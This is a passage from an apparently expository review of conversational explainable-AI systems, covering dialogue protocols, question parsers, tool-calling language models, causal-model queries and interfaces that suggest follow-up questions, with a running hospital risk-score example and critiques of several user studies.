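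However, an affirmation is weak evidence that an explanation has worked. *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* (2026), a study from the University of Gothenburg, collected 35 dialogues between pairs of people. One person had charts showing how a statistical model had estimated the other's personality from their taste in music. One listener asked why the model had rated them low on openness, and the explainer replied that they didn't like loud, high-energy music. The listener doubted that any of the music had been loud, but wrote "ok, I see". The explanation was wrong, probably because the explainer had misread the charts. Walton's examination might not have caught this either, because the listener could have understood the reply.

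### A stricter game for rule-based programs

*Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* (Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol for classifiers (programs that sort cases into classes) that use readable rules, such as decision trees. The program first states its classification, and then the two sides take turns. Only the user asks questions. In the main example, the program has classified a beer as a Blanche.

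| The user asks | The program replies |
|---|---|
| Why it is a Blanche | Its colour is pale and its bitterness is low |
| Why it isn't a stout | It would be one if its colour were black and its bitterness high |
| What bitterness means | A harsh, acrid taste |
| What counts as high bitterness | Anything from 47 to 250 |
| For another explanation of why it isn't a porter | A different set of changes that would make it one |

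The program can also reply that it has no answer. The conversation ends when the user accepts or rejects the classification.

The program enforces the protocol by keeping several lists. One holds every explanation the user has received, and another holds only those the user hasn't rejected by asking for an alternative. Others hold the features and classes the user can still ask about. For example, the user can ask what bitterness means only once for each explanation that mentions it.

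Stepin and colleagues also write the protocol as a grammar, a set of rules for building a conversation. A dialogue consists of a claim, an optional explanation block and an ending. The explanation block contains the answer to "why?", followed by any number of answers to "why not?", and each answer can include requests for definitions, details or alternatives. A developer can use the grammar to generate permitted conversations or check whether a recorded one is valid. The core rules aren't specific to beer, so they also work for other classifiers once the developer supplies the classes, features and definitions.

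No rule lets the user ask why a feature has its value. The user can learn what bitterness is and how much counts as low, but not why this beer has so little. That makes sense for a decision tree, which takes bitterness as an input and has no information about its causes. In the hospital program, the same protocol would stop the nurse from asking why the kidney function is 50, even though the program has an equation that explains the value.

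In the user study, participants chose a scenario about beer, basketball positions or thyroid disease. They saw one case and its classification, then questioned the program until they accepted or rejected the result. Stepin and colleagues collected 60 transcripts, some of which may come from the same people. Participants asked for an explanation in 57 of them, and those 57 contain 331 explanation-related requests, or nearly six each.

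The program offered 76 counterfactual explanations, and participants asked for an alternative to nearly half of them. Stepin and colleagues conclude that the explanation a program ranks as most relevant may not be the one a user finds most relevant. This is plausible, but participants had no real decision to make, and some may have asked out of curiosity. Others may have wanted a deeper reason, but the protocol had no move for requesting one. The study can't show whether people also want alternatives to the first answer to "why?", because the program had none.

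Almost every participant accepted the classification. All three classifications were correct, so the study didn't test whether participants would have rejected a wrong one. One participant in the basketball scenario wrote that "the system had the numbers, so I believed it from start to finish". The classifier in that scenario had been right only 54% of the time in testing. Another participant said they would have liked to ask about accuracy, but the protocol didn't include that question.

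The comments also show that some participants had trouble returning to earlier explanations. The program treats an explanation as finished once the user asks about a different class, as Stepin, Catala and Alonso-Moral explain in a shorter account of the game, *A Proof of Concept on Dialogue Games for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. One participant felt "stuck" on a counterfactual explanation and wanted to return to the original prediction. Another had moved on to IPA, a more bitter beer, and could no longer find out what counted as low bitterness for the Blanche.

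### Moves for walking a causal chain

A conversation about a causal chain needs four moves that neither protocol defines separately. The nurse must be able to go deeper, from a value to its causes; go sideways, to a cause she passed over earlier; challenge a link; and stop. The conversation below uses all four, with the sixty-year-old patient as the comparison.

| Nurse's move | What she asks or tells the program | The program's reply |
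|---|---|---|
| Opening question | Why the risk score is 76 rather than 56 | The drug level is 15 rather than 11, and the patient is 80 rather than 60 |
| Deeper | Why the drug level is 15 | The dose is 50 rather than 40, and kidney function is 50 rather than 70 |
| Deeper | Why kidney function is 50 | The patient is 80, and the program subtracts age from 130 |
| Challenge to a link | Age is a poor guide for this patient, whose kidney function was 70 in a test this morning | The program has only the equation and no test result. With a kidney function of 70, the drug level would be 13 and the score 68, so the alarm would still sound |
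| Sideways | Why the dose is 50 | The dose comes from the record, and the model has no equation for it |
| Stop | She will ask the doctor about the dose | The conversation ends |

The nurse is challenging the equation that links age to kidney function. If she had said that the patient was really 70, she would have been challenging a value in the record, and the program could have corrected the age without changing any equations. Instead, the program concedes that it has no measurement, then works out whether one would matter. It can't justify the equation, because nothing in the causal model is evidence that it is true.

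She could make this challenge only because the program had given her the equation. *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's distinction between data (facts about the case) and warrants (general rules connecting those facts to a conclusion). "The patient is 80" is data, and "kidney function is 130 minus age" is a warrant. The human explainers typically gave data and left the listener to infer the warrant. If the program had done the same, the nurse would probably have guessed that kidney function falls with age, but not that the equation applies the same decline to everyone.

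The conversation also reaches a dead end when she asks about the dose. The program should make clear that the model doesn't include any causes of the dose, so that she doesn't conclude there are none. In the Gothenburg study, a listener asked whether particular answers, such as a slight dislike of death metal, had led to the results. The explainer replied that they could see only what the answers added up to, and the listener said this made things a lot clearer.

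### What the program has to keep track of

Suppose the nurse types "and why is that?" after the first reply. "That" could mean the drug level, the patient's age, or the link between drug level and risk. The hospital program could display its interpretation before answering, as MYCIN did. To choose a sensible one, it needs a record of:

- the value it last explained and the causes it gave;
- the comparison patient, so that "why is the drug level 15?" still means 15 rather than 11;
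- the causes it has mentioned but not explained, so that she can return to the dose after asking about the kidneys;
- any value she has changed, such as the kidney function of 70, and whether later replies should use it.

Without the last item, a later question about "the score" could refer to either 76 or 68. The program still has to work out which move she is making from what she types, but the record narrows the possibilities.

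The record also helps the program interpret "ok". In Madumal and colleagues' protocol, an affirmation can end the dialogue, but in the Gothenburg dialogues, the explainer sometimes took one as a cue to give the next piece of information. If the program has given the drug level as a cause but hasn't yet mentioned age, "ok" probably means the nurse is ready for the rest.

A question can also contain a false assumption, so the program should check for one before looking for causes. One Gothenburg listener asked why they were neurotic, and the explainer pointed out that the score was minus 1.2. If the nurse asks why the patient's kidney function is so high, the program should first tell her that it is lower than the comparison patient's. MYCIN corrected some such mistakes, but the Gothenburg paper cites a review of 15 conversational explanation systems, none of which could identify and correct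 a user's false assumptions.

### Is the conversation part of the explanation?

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that an explanation's effectiveness depends partly on timing, tone and repair (correcting misunderstandings). They criticise earlier work for treating conversation mainly as a way to deliver explanations. Theirs is a position paper that uses three scenarios adapted from earlier research and presents no new data.

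In one scenario, a 72-year-old woman asks a medication app what prompted its concern. The app replies with her fatigue reports, average blood pressure and a score for how regularly she takes her medicine. The reply is accurate, but it confuses her, and she doesn't mention the problem to her doctor. Mathur and Desai accept that the technical language may be partly to blame, but put more weight on the app giving everything at once and ignoring how she usually talks. Both are present in the scenario, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In another scenario, an AI tutor gives a student called Kimi the same algebra explanation three times, but it doesn't address her mistake, which is about which term to isolate. Kimi needs an explanation with different content. The conversation matters because her repeated errors are a sign that the first explanation missed the problem.

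With a causal chain, the timing of the replies affects what a person learns. A nurse who stops after the hospital program's first reply will underestimate the effect of age. If the interface encourages her to continue, perhaps by suggesting the next question, she can come away with a different account of the same patient. On this point, Mathur and Desai are right that conversation does more than deliver a finished explanation.

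The argument is weaker for tone. A warmer reply about kidney function would give the same causes, and Mathur and Desai leave open whether an agent's manner changes what people understand or how willing they are to challenge it. Tone could matter a lot to someone like Margaret, but showing this would require an experiment that varied tone and kept the facts and their order the same.

Delivering a false reply well doesn't make it faithful, and copying human conversation too closely could make replies less faithful. One Gothenburg explainer linked a low neuroticism score to the listener's feelings about death metal, information the model had not used. When the researchers rewrote the dialogues with a program as the explainer, they left out unprompted explanations of this kind.

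Mathur and Desai recognise the danger in their third scenario. A travel assistant tells David that it prioritised family-friendly parks because he had mentioned travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. The reply is fluent and fits what he said earlier, so he may trust it too much. But he can't tell whether those preferences affected the recommendation or whether the assistant came up with that reason afterwards.

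## How does a typed question become a query on the causal model?

What happens between David's question and the reply determines whether his travel assistant worked out its reason or made one up. A program with a causal model can answer in four steps: interpret the question, choose an operation, run it on the model, and put the result into words.

Suppose the nurse types "why is the drug level so high?"

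| Step | What the hospital program does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Takes "so high" to mean 15 rather than the comparison patient's 11 | It compares the patient with the wrong case |
| Choose an operation | Picks the one that compares a variable's direct causes in two cases | It picks another, such as listing the main influences on the risk score |
| Run | Finds that dose and kidney function each added 2 | The equation is wrong about real patients |
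| Word the result | Replies that the dose is higher and kidney function lower, and that each raised the level by 2 | It leaves out a cause or adds one |

Only the third step uses the causal model. If the program makes a mistake in either of the first two steps, the nurse gets a correct answer, with plausible numbers, to a question she didn't ask.

A developer could avoid most of this interpretation by making users learn commands, as MYCIN's developers did. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 doctors and policy researchers who used explanation methods in their work, and 24 wanted a dialogue with no commands to learn. Lakkaraju and colleagues also warn that adding conversation to explanations creates new risks, because the system may misunderstand a question or run the wrong explanation.

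### Menus, parsers and language models that call tools

The Whyline and the beer classifier by Stepin and colleagues let users choose questions from a menu. A developer links each question to one operation, so the program doesn't have to interpret the user's wording. Users can still misunderstand a question on the menu, and they can't ask one that isn't there.

A parser translates the typed question into a small query language. Users can phrase a question as they like, and a developer can inspect the query that the program ran. But the parser may produce a valid query that doesn't match what the user meant, and the language may have no operation for what the user wants.

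In the newest design, a general-purpose language model reads descriptions of the available functions (known as tools), calls one and writes a reply from the result. The model can follow a long conversation without special training, but it can also answer without calling a tool or misreport what the tool returned. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models in a similar role, between a user and a planning program.

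### TalkToModel and InterroLang

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a parser for models that make predictions from tables of data. In one example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. The system selects those patients, gets the predictions, changes the BMI values and gets the predictions again. It replies that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of the group now and for 69.9% after the change.

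TalkToModel's change operation edits one column of the table and leaves the others unchanged, like a counterfactual search that changes a patient's age but not their kidney function. A causal model needs an operation that also recomputes every variable the edited one affects. TalkToModel's query language covers 30 of the 31 typical questions in a list based on interviews with AI product designers. However, like Stepin and colleagues' protocol, it has no operation that returns the causes of an input.

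To prepare the parser for a new data set, TalkToModel inserts the names of the data's features into ready-made pairs of questions and queries. This produces 20,000 to 40,000 examples for training the language model T5. When T5 writes a query, the system blocks any word that the query language doesn't allow at that point. Every query can therefore run, but it may still not match what the user asked.

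Slack and colleagues tested the parser on questions that crowd workers had rephrased. A query counted as correct only if it matched the intended one exactly. These are the results for the largest version of T5:

| Data set | All questions | Combinations of operations seen in training | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 63.5% | 74.6% | 44.6% |
| Reoffending | 66.4% | 76.9% | 24.1% |
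| Diabetes | 76.8% | 84.4% | 51.2% |

Exact matching can mark a query wrong even when it returns the same answer as the correct query. The results for new combinations are still worrying, because causal questions often combine a contrast with a hypothetical change.

In a user study, 45 healthcare workers answered some questions with TalkToModel and others with a clickable dashboard. They correctly answered 91.8% of the questions they completed with TalkToModel and 66.1% of those they completed with the dashboard. Slack and colleagues report that the conversational part failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 messages from participants. This low failure count is hard to reconcile with the parsing results, unless participants asked simpler questions or the count left out queries that were wrong but looked reasonable.

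*InterroLang* (2023) adapts TalkToModel to models that classify text, such as hate speech detectors. One part of its parser recognises the operation and another finds the details, such as which text the user means. The parser was right on 79% to 84% of the questions that participants typed in a user study, depending on the data set.

InterroLang also handles incomplete questions, using default values for optional details and asking the user for essential ones. If several operations seem likely, it asks which one the user meant. This doesn't catch errors where the parser assigns high confidence to the wrong operation.

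Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2024), in *CoXQL*, extended the list to 31 operations and tested newer language models as parsers. The best, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, reached 93.8% when the system also checked its queries against templates, and 68.1% without that check. No model correctly parsed "Top 3 important features for id 3!", and some filled in an explanation method, such as LIME, that the user had not asked for. Checking that the query is well formed would not catch this error, because LIME is a permitted value.

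### Replacing the parser with a language model

*SimXAI* gives a small language model 11 functions it can call. The language model first decides whether it needs a function to answer the question. If it does, it chooses one and takes the details from the question or the earlier conversation, asking the user for anything required that is missing. It then calls the function and puts the result into words. If it decides that it doesn't need a function, it answers from its own general knowledge, so nothing in the reply comes from the model the user is asking about.

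In tests, the language model chose the right function for 86% of single questions and for 92.5% and 96% of questions in two sets of longer conversations. Those two sets contain only 71 questions in total. The scores also cover only the choice of function, not the details the language model filled in, so setting the dose to 20 instead of 40 would still count as correct.

The stronger evidence is a study in which 30 people used TalkToModel with its original parser and with SimXAI in the parser's place. The data, the diabetes model and the explanation methods stayed the same. Participants answered 92.1% of questions correctly with SimXAI and 59.0% with the original parser, so replacing the parser alone can greatly improve how accurately people answer.

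The original parser did much worse in the SimXAI study than in Slack and colleagues' study, partly because Slack and colleagues left unanswered questions out of their score. Counting those as wrong would lower their 91.8% to about 79%. The SimXAI study also deliberately included questions that took several turns, which favored the system that was better at following a conversation.

A system can call tools and still answer a causal question without computing the answer. *CausalAgent* (Zhu, Chen and Cai, 2026) describes a language model that runs algorithms to infer a causal graph from data. In a demonstration using measurements of proteins in immune cells, a user asks how one protein would change after an intervention on another. The system answers by combining the graph with "domain priors", meaning general knowledge of the subject. The paper leaves estimating the size of effects to future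 work. A hospital program built this way might report that kidney function affects the drug level, but if it replied that the level would be 13, it would not have calculated that number.

### "Would a lower dose have helped?"

The nurse could mean at least two things by this question, and each requires a different query.

| What she may mean | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the comparison patient's dose have been low enough? | Set the dose to 40 and recompute | The score falls from 76 to 68, and the alarm still sounds |
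| Would any lower dose have been low enough? | Find the doses that keep the alarm silent | It stays silent at any dose below 30 |

A program that took the first meaning could reply "no" and one that took the second could reply "yes", and both would have calculated correctly. She couldn't learn from either reply whether the patient would have been better off, because the model has no variable for the illness that the drug treats.

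A menu would list the two questions separately. A parser might fill in 40 even though the nurse never mentioned it, much as the parsers in the *CoXQL* tests filled in LIME. A system using InterroLang's method would ask the nurse which question she meant if both operations seemed likely. One using SimXAI's procedure might not, because it asks only when a required detail is missing, and the conversation could supply the details for either function.

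Here the program can simply answer both readings of her question, although asking her to clarify would also be reasonable. If the reply gives the dose for each answer, she can also see how the program interpreted the question.

### CausalTrace: questions about a learned graph

CausalTrace is a system for finding the causes of manufacturing faults. It infers a causal graph from sensor readings, and an operator can type questions about the graph and add or remove links. Shyalika, Sharma and colleagues (*CausalTrace*, 2025) tested it on data from a laboratory assembly line that builds model rockets, where the faults were missing rocket parts.

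The graph covers eight variables. One algorithm found 20 links between them and another found 15, so at least five links appear in only one of the two graphs. To judge how reliable a link is, the system repeats the search on resampled data and gives the link a stability score of 1/(1 + *σ*), where *σ* is the standard deviation of the link's strength across the repeats. The system normally drops links that score below 0.6. Changing a sensor's units can change the score unless someone first puts the variables on a common scale.

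CausalTrace then calculates the total effect of each variable on every other. If the matrix **B** contains the direct effects and **I** is the identity matrix, the total effects are:

**T** = **I** + **B** + **B**² + **B**³ + … = (**I** − **B**)⁻¹

**B** covers one-step routes, **B**² covers two-step routes, and so on. In the hospital program, age directly adds 0.2 points to the risk score per year. The three-step route through kidney function and drug level adds another −1 × −0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The total is 0.6 points per year, or 12 points over 20 years.

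The system puts the matrix of total effects into the language model's prompt, along with other information about the factory. The language model reads the answer from this matrix instead of running a new query for each question. Total effects alone don't separate direct causes from indirect ones, so the language model also needs the graph to answer a question about direct causes.

Shyalika and colleagues list 19 questions that the system should be able to answer, which they call competency questions. They fall into four groups:

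- **The graph:** for example, does A cause C, and which variables directly affect B?
- **Effects:** what would happen to B if someone set A to a particular value?
- **Faults:** what are the three most likely causes of an abnormal value, and why isn't D one of them?
- **How the graph was learned:** which algorithm produced it, and which links are least reliable?

The last group lets an operator question the causal model itself, which the nurse can't do in the hospital program. The list also includes a question about a variable that isn't in the example graph, which tests whether the system notices a false assumption.

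Shyalika and colleagues report that, on average, 97% of CausalTrace's top two suggested causes matched those named by experts, compared with 51% for a method that ranked causes by correlation. But CausalTrace also used sensor limits set by experts. The researchers did not test those limits without the graph, so we can't tell how much the graph contributed.

For written answers, they report a ROUGE-1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.56 when they removed the system's structured knowledge of the factory. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer and ignores their order, so "A causes B" would match "B causes A" perfectly. This makes it a poor test of causal answers. Six human raters gave the answers an average of 4.59 out of 5 for agreement with reference answers. This is better evidence, although the questions in that test covered general qualities such as robustness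 and trustworthiness as well as causes.

An operator can also test a link by comparing its predicted effect with the factory's data, but the data record observations, not interventions. In the hospital program, an observed kidney function of 70 at a dose of 50 goes with a score of 64, while setting the eighty-year-old's kidney function to 70 at the same dose gives a score of 68. The test would therefore show a 4-point error even though the model is correct.

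### Questioning a driving simulator

A simulator can be used to answer causal questions even if nobody has written out a causal graph. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, which uses a language model to investigate why a simulated vehicle acted as it did. The user asks one question, and the language model then writes its own queries to the simulator, using four operations.

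| Operation | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| add | Runs the scene with an extra vehicle |
| remove | Runs the scene without a particular vehicle |
| whatif | Makes a vehicle take a chosen action at a chosen time |
| what | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

The first three are interventions. In the main example, a user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. When the language model removes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane, which suggests that vehicle 1 caused the move. Another query shows that vehicle 1 was changing lanes to the right. When the language model then makes vehicle 0 keep to its lane, the drive becomes less safe and less efficient. The final explanation is that vehicle 1 had blocked vehicle 0's path.

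After each result, the language model drafts an explanation and chooses another question. It stops when it judges that it has enough information, or after ten rounds. This is a step-by-step conversation about causes, but the user sees only the final answer.

Gyevnár and colleagues had five language models explain ten driving scenes, both with and without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged whether the explanations were correct by comparing them with explanations the researchers had written. It also used the models' explanations to predict each vehicle's goal and next action. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the model alone and the second is for the model with the simulator.

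| Language model | Correctness, from 1 to 5 | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |
| No explanation | – | 56% | 53% |

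Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues used the explanation from its best-scoring round, but gave the language model working alone only one attempt. Part of the improvement may come from choosing the best of several tries. The results for next actions are mixed, and no people took part, so the study doesn't establish that AXIS helps users.

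The simulator tests only the causes the language model proposes, so an explanation can be wrong even when the simulator is accurate. When another vehicle drove irrationally, the language models never tried making a vehicle behave that way, so their explanations missed the cause. They also had trouble with vehicles hidden from view. In one round, Llama removed an unrelated vehicle and based its explanation only on that result. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may ask better questions.

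### When the wording adds a cause

Suppose the query about the drug level returns two causes, the dose and kidney function, each adding 2. A language model might write that the level is high because of the larger dose, weaker kidneys and dehydration. The program has no variable for dehydration, though it sounds plausible. The nurse can't see which parts of the sentence came from the calculation, and the two correct causes make the third more believable.

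InterroLang can explain a prediction in free text, but a separate language model writes the explanation, not the classifier that made the prediction. Participants rated these explanations highest on average among the explanation types, and after seeing one, they correctly guessed the classifier's output about 95% of the time. However, only six people took part, four of whom were the paper's authors, and a text written to justify a prediction may also reveal it.

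TalkToModel avoids adding causes to its replies by inserting the results into fixed sentences, called templates. Its replies also repeat the conditions of the query, such as "age greater than 30", so a user can spot some cases where the system misread the question. Templates can still mislead if the fixed words are wrong, as when Sevilla's program wrote "causes" for links that might not be causal.

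In *XAgent*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) use a language model to rewrite the template's answer in more natural language. The prompt tells the model not to add or omit any information and to leave anything in square brackets unchanged. They report that the model sometimes changed the brackets to parentheses anyway. This mistake is harmless, but it shows that the model doesn't always follow the prompt.

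A developer can also check the language model's text after it is written. In the SimXAI tests, human judges found that 93.6% of replies in one set and 91.5% in the other matched what the function had returned. A second language model, used as an automatic judge, agreed with them about 90% of the time. Approving every reply would have produced at least as much agreement, so this figure is no evidence that the automatic judge can find the replies that don't match.

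*SimXAI* also criticises a system called ECHO for relying on users to ask again until they are satisfied. The objection is sound, because a user who doesn't know the real cause will probably accept any plausible one.

As a simpler check, the hospital program could compare the causes named in the reply with those the query returned, and reject the reply if they differ. This would catch the error about dehydration, but it would miss a reply that named the right causes and said that better kidney function had raised the drug level. The program would therefore also have to check the direction and size of each effect. It could also display the query and its result beside the reply, so that the nurse could compare them herself.

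## How does the interface guide what the user asks next?

Even when every reply is accurate, the nurse has to decide what to ask next. The hospital program makes this easy because no variable has more than two direct causes. If every variable in a larger model had three direct causes, four rounds of "why?" could lead to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 causes, and she would have time to ask about only a few.

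Newcomers may also not know what they can ask. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) collected 40 conversations that people from four groups of disciplines had with two systems that explain predictions. Of their questions, 87 were about general concepts, such as what a deep learning model is. When Fouilhé and colleagues piloted their planning system, lay users often struggled to phrase questions. They used the explanations less than intended and asked only a narrow range of questions.

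An interface can guide users in several ways, but each can also keep something out of view.

| Guidance | In the hospital program | What the nurse may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name only some causes | Give the drug level as the reason for the score and leave out age | The 4 points that age adds directly |
| Limit the depth of each reply | Give direct causes only, then wait | The 8 points that age adds through the kidneys |
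| Suggest questions | Offer a button for "Why is the drug level 15?" | Any branch without a button |
| Show the graph and mark the links she has followed | Display every link, with the visited ones in colour | The size of each effect, and causes outside the model |

Wallis and Shortliffe's expertise setting, which dropped steps from a causal chain, was an early version of the first.

### How people choose which causes to mention

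People rarely list every cause either. Miller's survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports the psychologist Denis Hilton's argument that causal chains are often too large to comprehend. Hilton drew the chain for a few-paragraph story about a fatal car accident, and the chain contained over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant.

The story comes from experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr Jones drives through a yellow light, and a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. Participants imagined that they belonged to Mr Jones's family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". When he took an unusual route home in the story, they tended to change the route in their answers. When he left early, they tended to change the departure time instead. Participants who imagined belonging to the truck driver's family more often changed something the driver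 had done.

People also favour causes that somebody controlled. In another experiment, a man gets home too late to help his wife after four delays, one of which was his own decision to stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly imagined undoing the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. These experiments tested which events people imagine undoing, but the survey finds that people use similar criteria when they choose what to include in an explanation.

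*Explainable AI* (2017) describes how people select causes from a causal chain. Explainers usually give one or two causes. They prefer causes close to the event, but they choose a more distant one if it is a human action or something abnormal.

Someone explaining the patient's risk score in this way would probably cite the dose, because a doctor set it and can still change it. This suits a nurse who wants to know what to do. But age accounts for 12 of the 20 extra points and dose for only 8, so if she heard only about the dose, she would misjudge why this patient scores higher than the sixty-year-old.

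Hilton distinguishes two reasons an explainer may leave out a possible cause. The explainer may discount it, deciding that it probably wasn't a cause because another explanation fits better, or background it, accepting that it was a cause but judging it irrelevant to the question. The listener can't tell from the omission alone which reason applied.

Listeners also draw conclusions from which cause a speaker cites. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) models this with an example in which a speaker cites an unusual cause, a thatched roof. Speakers prefer to cite the unusual cause when the event needed both causes, and the normal one when either would have been enough. The listener can therefore infer that the thatch alone was not enough.

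This inference works only if the speaker chooses causes as people do. A program might instead name whichever cause contributed most, or stop after one to save space. If the hospital program gave only the high dose as the reason for the drug level, the nurse could reasonably assume that the patient's kidneys were normal.

### Suggested questions about a plan

Fouilhé and colleagues added a Question Suggester in response to their pilot. Their system helps someone decide which goals a plan should meet when there isn't time for all of them. The user selects some goals, the planning program looks for a plan that meets them, and the user can ask about the result before trying another selection. After each selection, the language model GPT-4.1-mini writes one to three questions, which appear as buttons above the text box. The user can click one or type something else.

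The model receives the selected goals, the goals that the plan meets or misses, and the earlier conversation. It is prompted to suggest varied questions that name actual goals and don't repeat what the user already knows. If no plan exists, it should first suggest questions about why the selection is impossible and how to fix it. If a plan exists, it should suggest questions about the goals the plan misses. After an explanation, it should suggest questions that explore the conflict in more detail.

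A separate program computes the answers. In the paper's small example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but cooking and the match are both in the evening. The program computes two kinds of sets:

- A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, although a plan could meet them if the user dropped any one. Here, the conflict is cooking and the match.
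- A minimal correction is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest possible, with none removed unnecessarily. Here, the parent can give up either cooking or the match.

Each correction has to include at least one goal from every conflict. If shopping also clashed with the match, the parent could give up the match, or give up both cooking and shopping.

The program uses these sets to answer six types of question.

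| Question | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| Why is my selection impossible? | The conflicts among the selected goals |
| How can I make it possible? | The corrections |
| Why doesn't the plan meet this goal? | The goals in the plan that conflict with it |
| What if I add this goal? | The goals in the plan that the user could no longer keep |
| Can I add this goal? | Yes or no, assuming the user keeps every goal the plan already meets |
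| How can I add this goal? | What the user would have to give up |

The program returns only sets of goals, so it can't explain why two goals conflict. If the parent asked why cooking clashes with the match, the language model would have to supply the reason.

### What people did with the suggestions

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people recruited online. After a practice task, each participant had 15 minutes to plan a family's day. There were 19 possible goals, with 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Each goal was worth points, and participants earned a bonus for getting close to the maximum of 27. The language model and the planning program were not given the point values, so they could explain conflicts but could not identify the best plan.

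One group of 66 people used the language-model interface, which suggested questions and also let them type their own. The other 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and got template answers. The first group scored 20.8 on average and the second 20.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ten people in the first group and nine in the second reached the maximum score. However, the first group rated its interface as significantly more helpful for improving plans and making the task easier.

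The language-model group asked half as many questions, an average of 11.4 compared with 22.8. However, one typed or suggested question could cover several goals, and the program ran an average of 41.7 queries to answer this group's questions. Participants in this group could therefore get more information with fewer questions, but this didn't measurably improve their scores.

The study by Fouilhé and colleagues provides good evidence that suggestions affect what people ask. Participants in the language-model group chose a suggestion for 61.7% of the 1,679 questions collected. That total probably includes the practice task, because 66 people asking 11.4 questions each would give only about 750. Participants asked far more "can" questions than any other type, which Fouilhé and colleagues think may be because the Question Suggester often offered one about adding goals while keeping the current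 selection.

That question can also leave a user with a worse plan. In the small example, suppose the match is worth 3 points, cooking 2 and shopping 1. A parent who chooses cooking and shopping gets 3 points. If the parent asks whether the plan can include anything else, the correct answer is no. But swapping cooking for the match would give 4 points, which the parent would learn by asking how to add the match. The language model also receives the corrections, so it might mention the swap without being asked. Even so, a preference for "can" questions may partly explain why the scores were so similar.

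People who asked more questions tended to score higher in the language-model group (r = 0.33), but not in the other group. The questions may have helped, or keener participants may have both asked more and planned better. Half of the conversations ended after one question and one reply, although the model was prompted to encourage further conversation.

The study can't isolate the effect of the suggestions because the groups also differed in whether they could type and in how the system worded its answers. A better comparison would give every participant the language model and show the buttons to only half.

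### Follow-ups that complement, replace or validate

Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more*, concentrate on what a user might want after receiving an explanation. Their Intent Fulfilment Framework first sorts questions by the user's purpose. A user may want to know how well the system performs, what to do about its output, whether it complies with laws or principles, how it makes decisions, or where its faults are. For each question, the designers recommend one explanation and classify the alternatives as three types of follow-up:

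- **Complement:** adds something that helps the user understand the first explanation.
- **Replacement:** takes the place of the first explanation, often with contrasting information.
- **Validation:** provides a way to check the first explanation.

In one sample conversation, a loan applicant asks how the system reached its decision and gets a feature attribution. The applicant then asks for complementary information about it. Next, they ask what they could change, get a counterfactual explanation, and ask to validate it. The system responds with similar past applications.

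Each of these follow-ups gives another view of the same prediction, and none is designed to explain why an input has its value. A program with a causal model could use the framework alongside repeated "why?" questions. For example, the nurse could check the program's claim about kidney function by asking for measurements from other eighty-year-olds.

Wijekoon and colleagues tested two versions of a loan chatbot on 54 people. Twenty-five received only the recommended explanations, while the other 29 could also ask for follow-ups. The second group gave more positive ratings, but the study compared the number of responses without adjusting for the four extra people in that group. It also reported no significance test for the ratings and did not test understanding.

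The comparison has another problem, because the chatbot always gave the follow-up group a written description of each explanation and gave the other group none. Members of the other group complained that the explanations were too technical, and five asked for more text. The written descriptions could therefore account for much of the difference in satisfaction, even if the choice of follow-ups had no effect.

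The follow-up group spent an average of about 18 minutes on the study, compared with about 13 for the other group, but often explored fewer topics. Ten of its 29 members asked about only two of the three available purposes, as did two of the 25 in the other group. Wijekoon and colleagues infer that the follow-ups had met these participants' needs. The participants may also have felt that they had spent long enough. Either way, an interface that encourages people to stay with one explanation may make them less likely to ask about something else.

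### Asking more than an explanation can answer

Users can also go wrong without asking anything, by drawing a conclusion that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues studied this by interviewing nine people with no formal training in machine learning. The participants looked at explanations of a program that scores applications for a higher credit limit and approves those scoring at least 50. An applicant called Alex had scored 31.

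The interviewees saw three explanations, one at a time, and answered four questions about each: which features mattered most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, what would happen if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to score 50. No single explanation gave enough information to answer all four. Interviewees often didn't recognise this and made up an assumption about how the explanation worked.

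| Explanation | What it shows | Unsupported conclusions, with the number of people who drew them |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each feature raised or lowered this score | What would happen if a feature increased (4); what Alex should change (3) |
| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest changes that would give a different result | Which features mattered most (7); whether a current value helped or hurt (4); what would happen if a feature increased (1) |
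| Curves for individual features | How Alex's score changes as one feature varies | Which features mattered most (9); whether a current value helped or hurt (6); how the score changes for other applicants (9) |

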